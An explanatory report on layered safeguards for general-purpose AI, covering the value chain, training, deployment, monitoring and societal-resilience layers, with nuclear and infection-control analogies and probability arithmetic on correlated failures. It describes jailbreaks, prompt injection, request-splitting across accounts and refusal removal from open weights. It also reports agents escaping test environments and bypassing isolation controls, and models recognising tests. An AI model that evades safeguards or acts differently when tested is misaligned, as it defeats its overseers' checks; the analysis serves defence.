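# Defence in depth for general-purpose AI: layered safeguards and who is responsible for them

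## General-purpose AI, the stages of its life and the parties involved

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards against the same harm, so that the failure of one does not by itself let the harm happen. A safeguard here is any technical, organisational or legal measure for preventing or limiting harm. Nuclear power makes the most prominent use of the idea, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). AI developers and governments have since applied it to general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, and that other firms can build into many products.

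Safeguards need layering because each is weak on its own. Users can sometimes get a dangerous answer from a model trained to refuse by rephrasing the question or breaking it into smaller steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this and similar failures in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They conclude that preventing certain harms may take several safeguards in combination. Making one safeguard very strict is a poor substitute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the filters and rules around a model can block too much as well as too little, and that the right setting shifts as models and their uses change.

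### From training data to daily use

The value chain is the sequence of parties that supply, build, adapt, host, sell and use an AI system. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists these parties with examples. One company can have several roles in the chain. OpenAI, for instance, trains the GPT models and runs a store where others offer applications based on them.

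Building a model starts with data providers, which collect, label or supply the text, images and other material for training. Common Crawl, which gathers web pages, is one of them. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, then cleans the material and removes duplicates. Data providers and developers can apply the first safeguard at this stage by removing text that would teach the model dangerous skills.

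In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training procedure gradually changes the weights until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own the chips, while others rely on an infrastructure provider, a party that supplies chips, data centres or cloud services, such as Nvidia or Amazon Web Services. The developer directs the training, but the infrastructure provider can add a safeguard by verifying, through the hardware, that only authorised processes are running.

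The developer then refines the model in post-training. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

Before release, the developer tests the model, often with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and tries to make the model misbehave. As a safeguard, the developer commits in advance to add protections or hold the model back if the tests show a dangerous ability. This safeguard depends on the tests revealing such abilities. They can miss some because models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than they used to.

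Developers usually release a model as part of a system, which combines it with other software such as a chat window, web access and content filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The developer decides who gets access and how. A staged release, to a small group first and then to larger ones, gives the developer time to find faults while few people are exposed to them.

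After that, other organisations adapt the model. A downstream developer modifies another organisation's model or builds it into a product, for example in medicine or finance. It may do so by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. Many downstream developers get their models from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which held more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. The natural safeguard is to test the model again after adapting it, since adaptation can unintentionally weaken earlier protections. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. They also say that the downstream developer may know little about how the original developer built the model, and that the original developer cannot foresee every change others will make.

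A deployer, such as a hospital or an airline with a customer service chatbot, uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others. The deployer can require a member of staff to approve any decision with serious consequences. Users, who come last in the chain, can check an answer before acting on it and report faults to the developer, which keeps updating the system while it is in service.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

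These parties face three broad types of harm. Misuse means that someone sets out to do damage with an AI system, as in fraud or a cyberattack. A malfunction is a failure of the system to work as its developer or user intended; lawyers, for example, have filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up. Systemic harm comes from the wide use of AI across society, and it can occur even if every system works properly and every user means well. Job losses are one possible case, and weaker critical thinking among people who rely heavily on AI tools is another. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for dangers specific to the most capable models.)

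A safeguard against misuse has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. A filter that catches nearly all accidental harms may still fail against someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. Most malfunctions don't involve an adversary, and deployers can do a lot about them with human review and with sandboxing, which restricts what an AI system can change in the outside world. However, human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves.

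Systemic harm is harder to fit into the scheme because there is often nothing for a filter to block. Job losses across a profession, for example, don't result from any single chatbot answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe defence in depth as a response mainly to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and expect it to matter less for systemic risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already warned that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own. Measures that address job losses, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, lie mostly outside the AI industry.

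### The four layers

A layer is a group of safeguards that act at the same stage. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement published between the two editions of the safety report, depicts four layers as slices of Swiss cheese. The image was already familiar from infection control. The holes in each slice represent that layer's weaknesses, and a threat causes harm only if it gets through every slice. The four layers are training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience.

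A person with little laboratory experience might ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make such a weapon. It is less certain how much that help would matter, since an attacker would also need to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures.

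**Training.** The developer may have removed certain specialist texts from the training data, in which case the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. Such filtering seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour. It is never complete, because the datasets are enormous and the sorting makes mistakes. It also removes useful knowledge, since much of what could help an attacker also helps people who develop medicines. If the model does have the knowledge, its training may still lead it to refuse the request.

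**Deployment.** Even if the model would answer a request, either of two filters around it can end the exchange. One screens the request and the other screens the answer. The company can also check who its users are before giving them access to sensitive functions.

A user may try a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks put the request in cipher or in a language that is rare in the training data. Developers collect known jailbreaks and train their models to resist them, while attackers look for new ones.

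A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used "prompt injection" more broadly, for inputs designed to get round safeguards in general, so figures under that name may include jailbreaks.

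**Monitoring after deployment.** A forbidden request can be split into parts that each look innocent and pass both filters. A developer that reviews activity over a longer period may notice that one account has been making such a request in parts, and can close the account. The developer is presumably less likely to notice if the person spreads the questions over several accounts or companies. Bengio and colleagues' examples for this layer are watermarks, which are faint patterns that identify text, images or sound as AI-generated, and records of where content came from. Those tools help people trace a faked video but would do little against a request split into parts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list user monitoring among the controls at deployment, so the border between the two layers is not sharp.

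The last layer is societal resilience, the ability of institutions outside the AI industry to resist, absorb and recover from harm. An attacker needs more than advice to make a biological weapon, so companies that make synthetic DNA can help by screening orders for dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. If an attack took place anyway, disease surveillance could detect the outbreak early, contact tracing and quarantine could slow it, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics would help with recovery. These measures don't depend on where the attacker got the information, so they can still help after every safeguard on the AI system has failed. However, there is little concrete evidence so far on how effective resilience measures are against harms that involve AI.

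### Open and closed weights

The example so far assumes that the model runs on a company's own servers. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an application or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and change the weights. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a developer lets customers fine-tune a model through an interface without handing over the weights. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data and code.

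Open weights have advantages. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to another company, researchers can study the model closely, and groups with little money can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. But the person in the example can also download the model, retrain it so that it no longer refuses, and run it on a private computer. The company's filters no longer apply, and it has no account to close or activity to review. Deployment safeguards and monitoring both fail because the company no longer runs the model, and refusal training fails too. The remaining layers are the filtering of the training data, which is harder to undo, and societal resilience.

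A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A hosting platform can take the model down, which will deter many casual users, but people who have already saved copies can keep using them. The public would be in much the same position if a closed model's weights were stolen.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) deals with specialised models of biological data, which cannot refuse requests because they have no representation of the user's intent. It ranks access control as the most consequential layer for these models because access determines whether anyone can enforce the later safeguards. Chatbots can refuse requests, but the same argument applies to their filters and monitoring.

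Keeping a model's weights closed does not fully prevent misuse, because a person refused by one company can try another. Tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, showed that safeguards differ greatly between companies and between types of danger. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public less when people can use a comparable model with weaker ones.

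### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well layering works. Experience in nuclear safety and infection control shows what layers can achieve, though in settings unlike AI. Probability theory gives the conditions under which another layer helps, but not whether real safeguards meet them. Controlled tests measure safeguards directly, but only against attacks the testers thought to try. Company records and incident reports come from actual use, but omit whatever companies missed or kept private. An analysis of the value chain can show which party is able to act, a survey can show whom specialists hold responsible, and legal texts can show what the law requires, but none of these shows what the parties actually do.

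## Layered protection in nuclear safety and infection control, and its transfer to AI

AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear safety, which has the most detailed scheme for layered protection, and from infection control, which has one of the simplest. How much they can learn from these schemes depends on whether the reasons that layers work against a meltdown or an epidemic also apply to AI.

### Five levels of defence in a nuclear plant

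The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out the standard nuclear scheme in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The scheme has five levels, and each level after the first deals with what happens if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Example: a leaking cooling pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | Builders use strong pipes, and staff inspect them regularly |
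| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems and monitoring | Sensors pick up a small leak, and operators shut the reactor down |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency equipment and procedures | The pipe breaks, and emergency pumps send water to the fuel |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management | The pumps fail and fuel starts to melt, so staff bring in water by other routes and try to keep the containment building intact |
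| 5 | Limit the effects of a release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Authorities evacuate the area and restrict local food |

The early levels get most of the effort because preventing an accident is better than managing one, but the later levels are still required. Under the IAEA's design standards, an operator that has lost one level cannot use the remaining levels to justify running the reactor.

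The levels of defence are the equipment, procedures and people that keep a plant's physical barriers intact or limit the harm if they break. In a typical reactor, four barriers contain the radioactive material: the solid fuel itself, the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building.

The scheme depends on the levels being independent, so that a failure at one level does not disable the next. Suppose the sensors that detect a leak and the pumps that respond to it get their power through the same cable. A fire that burns through the cable would disable levels 2 and 3 together, and the plant would have less protection than its plans show. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

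Engineers have several ways to make such failures less likely. The simplest is redundancy, which means installing more machines than the plant needs, such as two diesel generators where one would do. This helps when a single machine breaks down by chance, but identical machines can share a flaw, so engineers also use different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as a steam-driven pump alongside an electric one. They place backup equipment in separate parts of the site so that one fire or flood is less likely to reach all of it.

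### How one wave defeated several levels at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. Their fuel still needed cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown, but the earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as planned, so up to this point the plant's defences were working.

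About 50 minutes later, a tsunami of roughly 14 metres reached the plant. TEPCO, the company that ran it, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. Water poured into the buildings, and 12 of the 13 emergency generators stopped supplying power. The plant had some variety in its equipment, since a few of the generators were air-cooled and didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two of these escaped the flood, but they were useless because the electrical panels that distributed their power were under water.

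The loss of electricity affected several levels at once. Operators at the worst-hit reactors could not read their instruments, most of the emergency cooling failed, and staff struggled to open the valves that relieve pressure in the containment. Fuel melted in three reactors. Hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings. One of those reactors had no fuel in it, and the hydrogen had apparently come from the reactor next door through shared ventilation pipes.

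Even the emergency response outside the plant suffered. Staff abandoned the official response centre, only about 5 kilometres away, within days because it had lost most of its communications in the earthquake and had no filters against radioactive dust. The response still did some good. More than 100,000 people left the area, and a United Nations scientific committee later found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation. However, the evacuation itself was harmful, and dozens of hospital patients died during or soon after it.

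The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. It shut down safely, largely because its builders had built it nearly 14 metres above the sea. In this case, a good decision at level 1 mattered more than extensive backup equipment.

In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at Fukushima Daiichi. The company had still not strengthened the plant when the tsunami struck in 2011, and had given the regulator the calculation only four days earlier. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident put much of the blame on a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was unthinkable. Such an assumption can weaken every level of defence, because the same people design, pay for and inspect them all.

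### Active errors and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason had already described this kind of weakness. In *Human Error* (1990) he distinguished active errors from latent ones, which he later called latent conditions. An active error is a mistake by someone doing the work, such as a pilot or a nurse, and usually has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators created earlier, and it can go unnoticed for years until something else goes wrong.

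The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 involved both an active error and a latent condition. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The active error was that the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The latent condition was that the captain could not see from the bridge whether the doors were shut, and managers had turned down earlier requests for a warning light. Disciplining the crew member would have left that condition in place on the company's other ships.

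Reason used slices of Swiss cheese to show how such weaknesses combine. The holes come from active errors and latent conditions. In his best-known account, in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, the holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up. Reason thought the practical point of the model was that an organisation can look for and remove latent conditions before an accident, even though nobody can foresee every mistake a tired person will make.

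The main criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that it is vague about what the holes are and why they line up. An investigator can always draw a row of holes after an accident, but the model doesn't help much in finding them beforehand. Other safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker, have objected that real defences can support or weaken one another, unlike separate slices. For example, a nurse who knows that a pharmacist checks every prescription may check less carefully.

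Reason accepted that the picture was a simplification. In a 2006 review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, he and two colleagues treated it mainly as a way to explain how well-defended systems break down. It seems right to use it the same way in AI. A diagram with four slices shows which safeguards exist, but an engineer still has to find out whether they would fail for the same reason.

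### A worked example from infection control

The Swiss cheese model became widely known in public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Australian virologist Ian Mackay drew a version with slices for measures such as masks, ventilation, testing and vaccines. No single measure was enough, but the measures worked in different ways. For example, ventilation removes virus from the air, while isolation keeps infectious people away from others.

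The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 3 others. Three measures cut transmission by 60%, 40% and 30%, so they leave 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 of it. If each measure works equally well whether or not the others are in place, the share that remains is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.168, or about 0.5, new cases.

An outbreak grows if each case leads to more than one new case on average, and shrinks if it leads to fewer than one. With all three measures in place, 100 cases would lead to about 50 new cases, those would lead to about 25, and the fifth round of infection would produce only about 3. The outbreak would die out even though every measure lets some infections through. The table shows what happens if some of the measures are missing.

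| Measures in place | Share of transmission left | New cases per case | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.00 | Grows |
| 60% measure only | 0.40 | 1.20 | Grows |
| 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.72 | Dies out |
| 60% and 30% | 0.28 | 0.84 | Dies out |
| 40% and 30% | 0.42 | 1.26 | Grows |
| All three | 0.168 | 0.50 | Dies out |

In this example, the outbreak still ends if the population loses either one of the weaker measures, but not if it loses the strongest. With only the 40% and 30% measures, new cases would increase about tenfold in ten rounds. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how safe a population is, because some layers matter much more than others.

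Multiplying the shares is valid only if the measures don't fail together. In practice they sometimes do, since a person who refuses a vaccine may also be less likely to wear a mask or stay at home when ill.

Hospitals have reported large benefits from combining simple measures. In a 2006 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Peter Pronovost and colleagues looked at infections from catheters that deliver drugs into a large vein. Staff in 103 intensive care units, mainly in Michigan, adopted five practices: washing their hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall,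 and it cannot show how much each practice contributed. An AI company that introduces several safeguards together and then sees less misuse has the same difficulty.

### How AI researchers adapted the idea

Some early work on layered protection for AI took its categories from computer security. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), Shaun Ee and colleagues described three ways to organise the safeguards on the most advanced models.

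Their functional version sorts safeguards by the job they do. It follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cybersecurity framework includes jobs such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. A company that sorts its safeguards this way might find that it has many ways to block an attack but no plan to recover from one.

The life-cycle version assigns safeguards to stages of a model's development and use. It would show, for example, that a company tests its models thoroughly before release but hardly monitors them afterwards. The threat-based version uses security specialists' catalogues of techniques that attackers have used. A company can check what safeguards it has against each technique. This version gives more specific answers than the other two, but it is weak against techniques that nobody has recorded yet.

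Ee and colleagues advised companies and governments to start with the functional version, because NIST had already published a framework for managing AI risks. They wanted a detailed life-cycle model and a catalogue of threats to come later.

Later reviews have mostly arranged safeguards by where or when they apply. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, used infection control to explain defence in depth and extended the idea beyond the model to controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. In the four-layer scheme that Bengio and colleagues published later that year, societal resilience serves much the same purpose as level 5 in a nuclear plant, since it limits harm after the other layers have failed.

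In August 2026, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, grouped five current practices differently. It placed data filtering and post-training at the model level, and monitoring and access control at the deployment level. It put pre-release testing in a separate category, governance, because the results inform decisions about the release and the other safeguards. This scheme has no layer for societal resilience, which is reasonable for a review of technical measures. Because these schemes differ, the number of layers on a diagram is partly a matter of presentation.

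The nuclear levels follow the course of an accident, and engineers design each one to work when the previous one has failed. The layers in all of these AI schemes mostly follow the life of a product instead. In that four-layer scheme, for instance, watermarks come after filters, but they don't back up a filter that has let through instructions for a weapon. A developer who wants the nuclear kind of protection would have to take each danger separately, assume a safeguard has failed, and ask what would stop the harm next.

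### Borrowing hazard levels and inspectors

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. It adapted these partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that people may expect AI companies to give a similar level of assurance. It concluded that the current policies fall short. This result shows how far the companies are from older industries' practice, but not whether that practice would work equally well for AI.

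An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would turn some of these comparisons into government policy. The three-part proposal criticises the current arrangement, in which a few companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection those models need.

The first is a common hazard scale. NIST, the national laboratories of the Department of Energy, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and list the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for putting it into practice.

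The scale is modelled on two others. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely according to how much radioactive material they contain. A facility in the top category could cause serious harm beyond the site, while one in the lowest could do so only in its immediate area. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels for laboratories. Work at level 1 involves microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill and needs little special equipment. Level 4 is for microbes such as the Ebola virus, and scientists there use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Anthropic had already loosely based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels in 2023.

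The second part of the proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and check the safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. The proposal compares this arrangement to federal oversight of nuclear plants and large banks. It also mentions the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens.

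The third part would require documented risk assessments and independent testing before AI is used in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, gaps in testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk or recklessly ignored warning signs could face penalties and civil liability for the resulting harm.

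Of the three parts, the hazard scale may be the hardest to transfer. Inspectors can measure the radioactive material in a building, and doctors know how deadly Ebola is from treating patients. Evaluators have to infer an AI model's danger from tests, which can miss abilities. The danger can also change after release, when someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools. Testing the scale against real incidents would help, but there have been few incidents involving the most serious harms on the list.

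A hazard scale also sets only how much protection a model needs. The proposal has no rule that the protections must be independent, so a company could meet a demanding level with several filters that all miss the same kind of request. The examiners might notice this, and they might also find latent conditions that managers have put off fixing. But on-site inspection does not guarantee safety. Japan's regulator had inspectors stationed at Fukushima Daiichi, and the plant was still unprepared for the tsunami.

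### How far the comparisons hold

Nuclear engineers have two advantages that AI developers lack. They understand the physics of a reactor well enough to calculate how much heat the fuel will produce and how fast the water will boil away. They also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. In US plants, for example, an emergency diesel generator fails to start less than once in every hundred attempts. Engineers combine these failure rates to estimate how often a reactor will suffer serious damage.

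Even with these advantages, the estimates can be too optimistic. In 1988 the same nuclear advisory group set a target for existing plants of less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in the United States, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is more than three times the target rate, though five cases are too few for a precise comparison and some of the reactors were of old or unusual designs. A single tsunami led to three of the five cases, which suggests that such estimates are most likely to go wrong when failures share a cause.

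AI developers have much less basis for predicting failures. They can count how many harmful requests a filter misses in a test, but that figure may not hold for next month's requests or for a new model. There is also no accepted theory for predicting which inputs will make a model misbehave.

The bigger difference is that AI safeguards often face people who adapt. Cooling pipes don't adapt to the safeguards around them. Viruses do evolve, and new variants can partly escape immunity from vaccines, but they can't study a hospital's procedures and pick the ward with the worst ones. A person attacking an AI system can test one safeguard at a time, read about methods that worked for others, and switch to another company's model. Attackers therefore search for places where the holes in Reason's picture line up, instead of relying on chance.

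For deliberate misuse, then, security is a better guide than accident prevention, and Ee and colleagues were right to start there. Nuclear plants have guards and fences to stop a capable group of attackers, as well as equipment to deal with leaks and floods. The accident models remain useful for AI malfunctions that involve no attacker. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records can learn a lot from Reason about why a tired doctor might miss a detail the AI invented.

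Some AI systems also find and use gaps in the controls on them, whereas a reactor's containment building has to withstand heat and pressure but not attempts to get around it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one example, in which models got past isolation controls during tests with reduced safeguards.

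The infection example also depends on partial protection being enough, which isn't true for many AI harms. Public health officials can end an outbreak without preventing every infection, because they only need each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. Fraud is somewhat similar, in that if safeguards stop 83% of AI-assisted scams, they prevent a large share of the losses even though the rest get through.

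An attacker seeking a biological weapon may need to succeed only once. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each attempt has a 16.8% chance of getting past all the safeguards, the same share that remained in the infection example. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 84%. Detecting attempts and closing the attacker's account can reduce the number of tries, whereas blocking requests alone leaves the attacker free to try again. For this kind of harm, detection is therefore worth more than its effect on a single request. Measures outside the AI industry, such as DNA screening, can still stop an attacker whose request succeeded.

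Responsibility is also divided differently. A nuclear plant has one operator, which holds the main responsibility for its safety and controls most of the equipment on the site. A general-purpose model passes through many parties in a long value chain. Infection control is a less tidy but more realistic comparison for AI, because patients, hospitals, employers and governments each control only some of the measures.

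Nuclear safety and infection control offer little guidance on systemic harm. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, expect defence in depth to be less effective against this kind of harm, and the comparison with the two fields suggests why. Engineers and doctors know where to add a layer because radioactive material has to pass through a series of barriers to escape, and a virus has to travel from one person to another. Systemic harms such as job losses across a profession don't follow a comparable route.

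## When adding a layer reduces risk: the probability argument

In the infection example, we multiplied the shares of transmission that each measure left in place. The main mathematical argument for layered safeguards uses the same multiplication, though few people who recommend layers do the calculation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "nobody says what a layer is worth".

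### Independent failures and identical failures

Suppose a company has two filters, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. A harmful request gets through only if the first filter misses it and the second then misses it as well:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses a request that the first has missed)

If the filters are independent, the second is no more likely to miss a request that got past the first than any other request. The chance that both miss is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, if n independent safeguards each fail with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is qⁿ. Three independent filters that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%.

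Now suppose the second filter is an exact copy of the first. It misses every request the first missed, so the company still lets through 10%, however many copies it adds. The value of a new layer therefore depends on how well it catches the harmful requests that the existing layers miss. Testing each filter separately on a general sample of harmful requests does not measure this.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

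### Shared causes

Most real safeguards are somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often deal with this using the beta-factor model, which dates from work on nuclear plants in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each safeguard's failures comes from a common cause that disables every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. All the layers fail if the common cause occurs, which has probability βq, or if each layer happens to fail on its own:

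P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because a shared-cause failure and separate failures of all the layers could happen at the same time, but this makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is roughly eleven times the 0.1% for independent layers.

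| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 10% |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the risk never falls below 1%, however many layers the company adds. A fourth layer reduces it only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Keeping three layers but halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce it to about 0.6%. After the first two or three layers, it is usually better to look for shared causes than to add more safeguards of the same kind.

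A shared cause can be physical, like the flood at Fukushima. In an AI company, it might be a set of examples used to train two filters, or a team that wrote the code for both. Nuclear engineers often use values of β between 1% and 10%. AI developers lack the failure records to estimate β for their safeguards, so the 10% in this example is illustrative. The model is also crude, since a real common cause may disable only two layers out of three. More detailed versions allow for this but need even more data.

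### Some attacks are harder to stop

Layers can fail together even if they have no part or designer in common, because some attacks are difficult for every safeguard. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests come from skilled attackers, and that each of three filters misses 55% of these requests but only 5% of the others. Each filter still misses 10% overall. If the filters are independent within each group, the share of harmful requests that gets past all three is

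0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%

This is about 17 times what a company would expect from multiplying the three average rates. More than 99% of the requests that get through come from the skilled attackers, who are presumably also best able to do harm with the answers.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported this kind of pattern in software. They ran 27 versions of the same program, each written separately by a different person, on a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than independence would predict. Programs written by AI have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who gave 224 problems to twelve AI models. Taking a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as independence would have allowed.

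*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. Both findings matter to developers who use one AI system to check another.

There is some direct evidence on AI safeguards too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, all protecting the same open-weight model. To measure how far the defences failed together, the researchers used a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs they could measure. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% if their failures are independent, 3.7% at a correlation of 0.30, and about 7.8% at a correlation of 0.75.

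Most of the correlation between different kinds of defence disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests the defences were correlated mainly because they struggled with the same hard attacks, not because they shared a hidden flaw. That offers a company little reassurance, because attackers can choose the hard attacks.

### Repeated attempts

So far the figures describe a single attempt. The earlier example of ten attempts to get help with a biological weapon rests on a general formula. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

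1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 7% chance per try, an attacker who makes ten tries has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated tries also add to the risk from shared causes of failure. Against three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has about a 10% chance of success. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause shared by all three, that chance rises to about 66%.

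Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending exactly the same request ten times may produce ten refusals, in which case the later tries don't raise the chance of success, but someone who learns from each refusal may do better every time. A method that works once may also keep working until the company notices.

A similar calculation gives the benefit of closing accounts. Suppose the attacker again has a 7% chance of success per try, and the company has a 20% chance of detecting each failed try and banning the account. With one account, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.2), or about 27%, however long they keep trying. However, an attacker who can open ten accounts has a chance of about 96%, so the ban is only useful if the company can also recognise the same person coming back.

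### False alarms

Every filter also blocks some harmless requests. If three independent filters each wrongly block 1% of them, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, even 3% of them can far outnumber the harmful requests stopped. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filters stop nearly all of the 100 and wrongly block about 30,000 others.

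The company could instead block a request only when at least two of the three filters flag it. If the filters are independent, this reduces wrongly blocked requests from 3% to about 0.03%. But if each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. The better rule depends on how serious the harm is. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent rude jokes.

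### Complacency and complexity

This arithmetic holds only if adding a layer doesn't change how well the others work, so it doesn't cover cases like the nurse who relies on the pharmacist's checks. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of dangerous cases, and the company hires a second who is equally good. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If each relaxes because of the other and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is almost no improvement on one reviewer. If each misses more than about 32%, the two do worse than the original reviewer did alone.

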